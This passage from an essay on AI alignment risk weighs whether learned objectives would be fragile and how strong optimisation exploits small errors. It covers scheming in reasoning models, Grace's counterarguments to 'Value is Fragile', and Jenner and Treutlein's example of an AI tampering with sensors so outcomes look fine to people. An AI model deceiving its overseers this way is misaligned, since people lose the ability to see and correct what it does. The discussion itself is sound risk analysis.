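Evidence from models that reason in writing may be more useful than either argument. According to *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, the written reasoning of such models contained no traces of scheming in regular training environments. This was true even of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose developers put no pressure on the reasoning to be harmless. One proposed explanation is an inductive bias that comes from the data and does not involve frequency. These models begin by imitating human text, in which a helpful agent who is secretly scheming while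 trying very hard to solve mathematics problems is very improbable.

### Would a blurred objective be harmful?

If all four steps hold and an AI ends up with a slightly blurred version of what its developers wanted, *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) gives reasons to expect a very bad outcome. A mind with almost all human values except boredom, our wish not to do the same thing over and over, might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of discovery without caring whether it discovers anything. Yudkowsky claims that human values have more than one part whose loss would leave the future worthless, but not that every omission would be this serious.

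Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that this is a strange meaning of "fragile". Removing boredom sets one component of value to zero, and such a large omission is weak evidence about the effect of small errors throughout. Human faces would also be fragile in this sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but networks that generate faces hardly ever leave out the nose. Leaving out boredom is the kind of mistake a person makes when writing down human values from memory, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A system that learned values from a great deal of data might make only small errors.

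Grace adds that people's values already differ, so a future shaped by an AI whose values fell within the human range need not be worse, in expectation, than one shaped by some other person. Even one person may reach different values after long reflection, depending on accidents of how the reflection went. Whether AI values are close enough to human ones is therefore a matter of degree, and nobody knows how close they need to be.

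The evidence on spectral bias fits Grace's picture better than it fits Yudkowsky's examples. A dislike of endless repetition affects many human choices and varies gradually with the number of repetitions, so gradient descent should learn it early. The bias would be more likely to remove exceptions, such as rituals that people want to repeat exactly. However, people have never had to choose between a varied life and a billion repetitions of a perfect moment, so the data may not determine what a network concludes about that choice.

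### What strong optimisation does to small errors

Small errors are safe if they are small everywhere. Let U be the true value of each outcome and U′ the learned version, and suppose that they never differ by more than ε. Let s be the outcome that is truly best and s′ the one that the AI thinks is best. Then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s) − ε ≥ U(s) − 2ε

The middle inequality holds because the AI prefers s′ to s. However hard the AI optimises, the result is at most 2ε worse than the best possible. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) grant Grace this point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*.

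They worry about errors that are small on average but very large in a few cases. Training keeps the average error low on the training data but doesn't limit the worst error. The danger depends on how the AI scores the bad cases. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would be disastrous, and the AI considers a number of randomly chosen plans and picks the one its learned objective scores highest. The table gives the chance that it picks a disastrous plan.

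| Plans considered | Disastrous plans score like any others | Disastrous plans score highest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 99.995% |

If the errors inflate the score, a wide enough search is almost certain to find one, but searching harder does not raise the risk when the errors are unrelated to the score.

Whether a blurred objective leads a strong optimiser to a disastrous plan depends on which other plans resemble it. The objective scores each plan roughly as the average of similar plans, so a disastrous plan among mediocre ones gets a mediocre score, and a strong optimiser passes it over. But a disastrous plan that closely resembles an excellent one can get a high score. For example, two plans for an operation might be identical except that one omits asking for the patient's consent. If the AI's objective hardly distinguishes the two,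 and skipping that step saves a little time, the plan without consent scores slightly higher. A weak optimiser might pick either plan, but a strong one will pick the plan without consent nearly every time.

Jenner and Treutlein give a different example, in which an AI tampers with the sensors that people rely on, so that everything looks fine when it is not. A learned reward could be accurate in ordinary situations and still give this outcome a high score. They point out that even a perfect model of which outcomes people would say they prefer would be unsafe to optimise, because people who cannot see the tampering will approve of the result. Better learning of fine distinctions would not be enough here, because the error is in the training signal and even a network with no spectral bias would reproduce it.

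They also reply to Grace's comparison with faces that a network can generate a typical face by imitating its data, whereas an AI meant to outperform people has to go beyond any example it has seen. The image that a face detector scores highest does not look like a face. Grace's example therefore supports optimism about systems that imitate human choices more than about systems that search for the best-scoring outcome.

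Belrose and Pope accept that hard optimisation exploits errors in a learned objective but doubt that the results would be dangerous. They describe a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a second network picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the model proposes an enormous number of plans, they expect the winner to be something like endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating, which is useless but not an attempt to take over the hospital. The second network learned from past medical plans, so extreme scores are likely to come from ordinary features, such as frequent cleaning, rather than exotic ones, such as blackmailing the administrators.

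The harm a blurred objective would do therefore depends heavily on how hard AI systems optimise. Grace argues that developers have reasons to avoid extreme optimisation. If strong optimisation of a slightly wrong objective leads to bad results, it will also cause smaller failures that customers notice, and companies will prefer systems that achieve most of what users want without serious side effects. Jenner and Treutlein instead expect pressure towards stronger optimisation, because people will keep giving AI systems harder tasks, and a task that no human can do requires the system to find plans that no human has tried.
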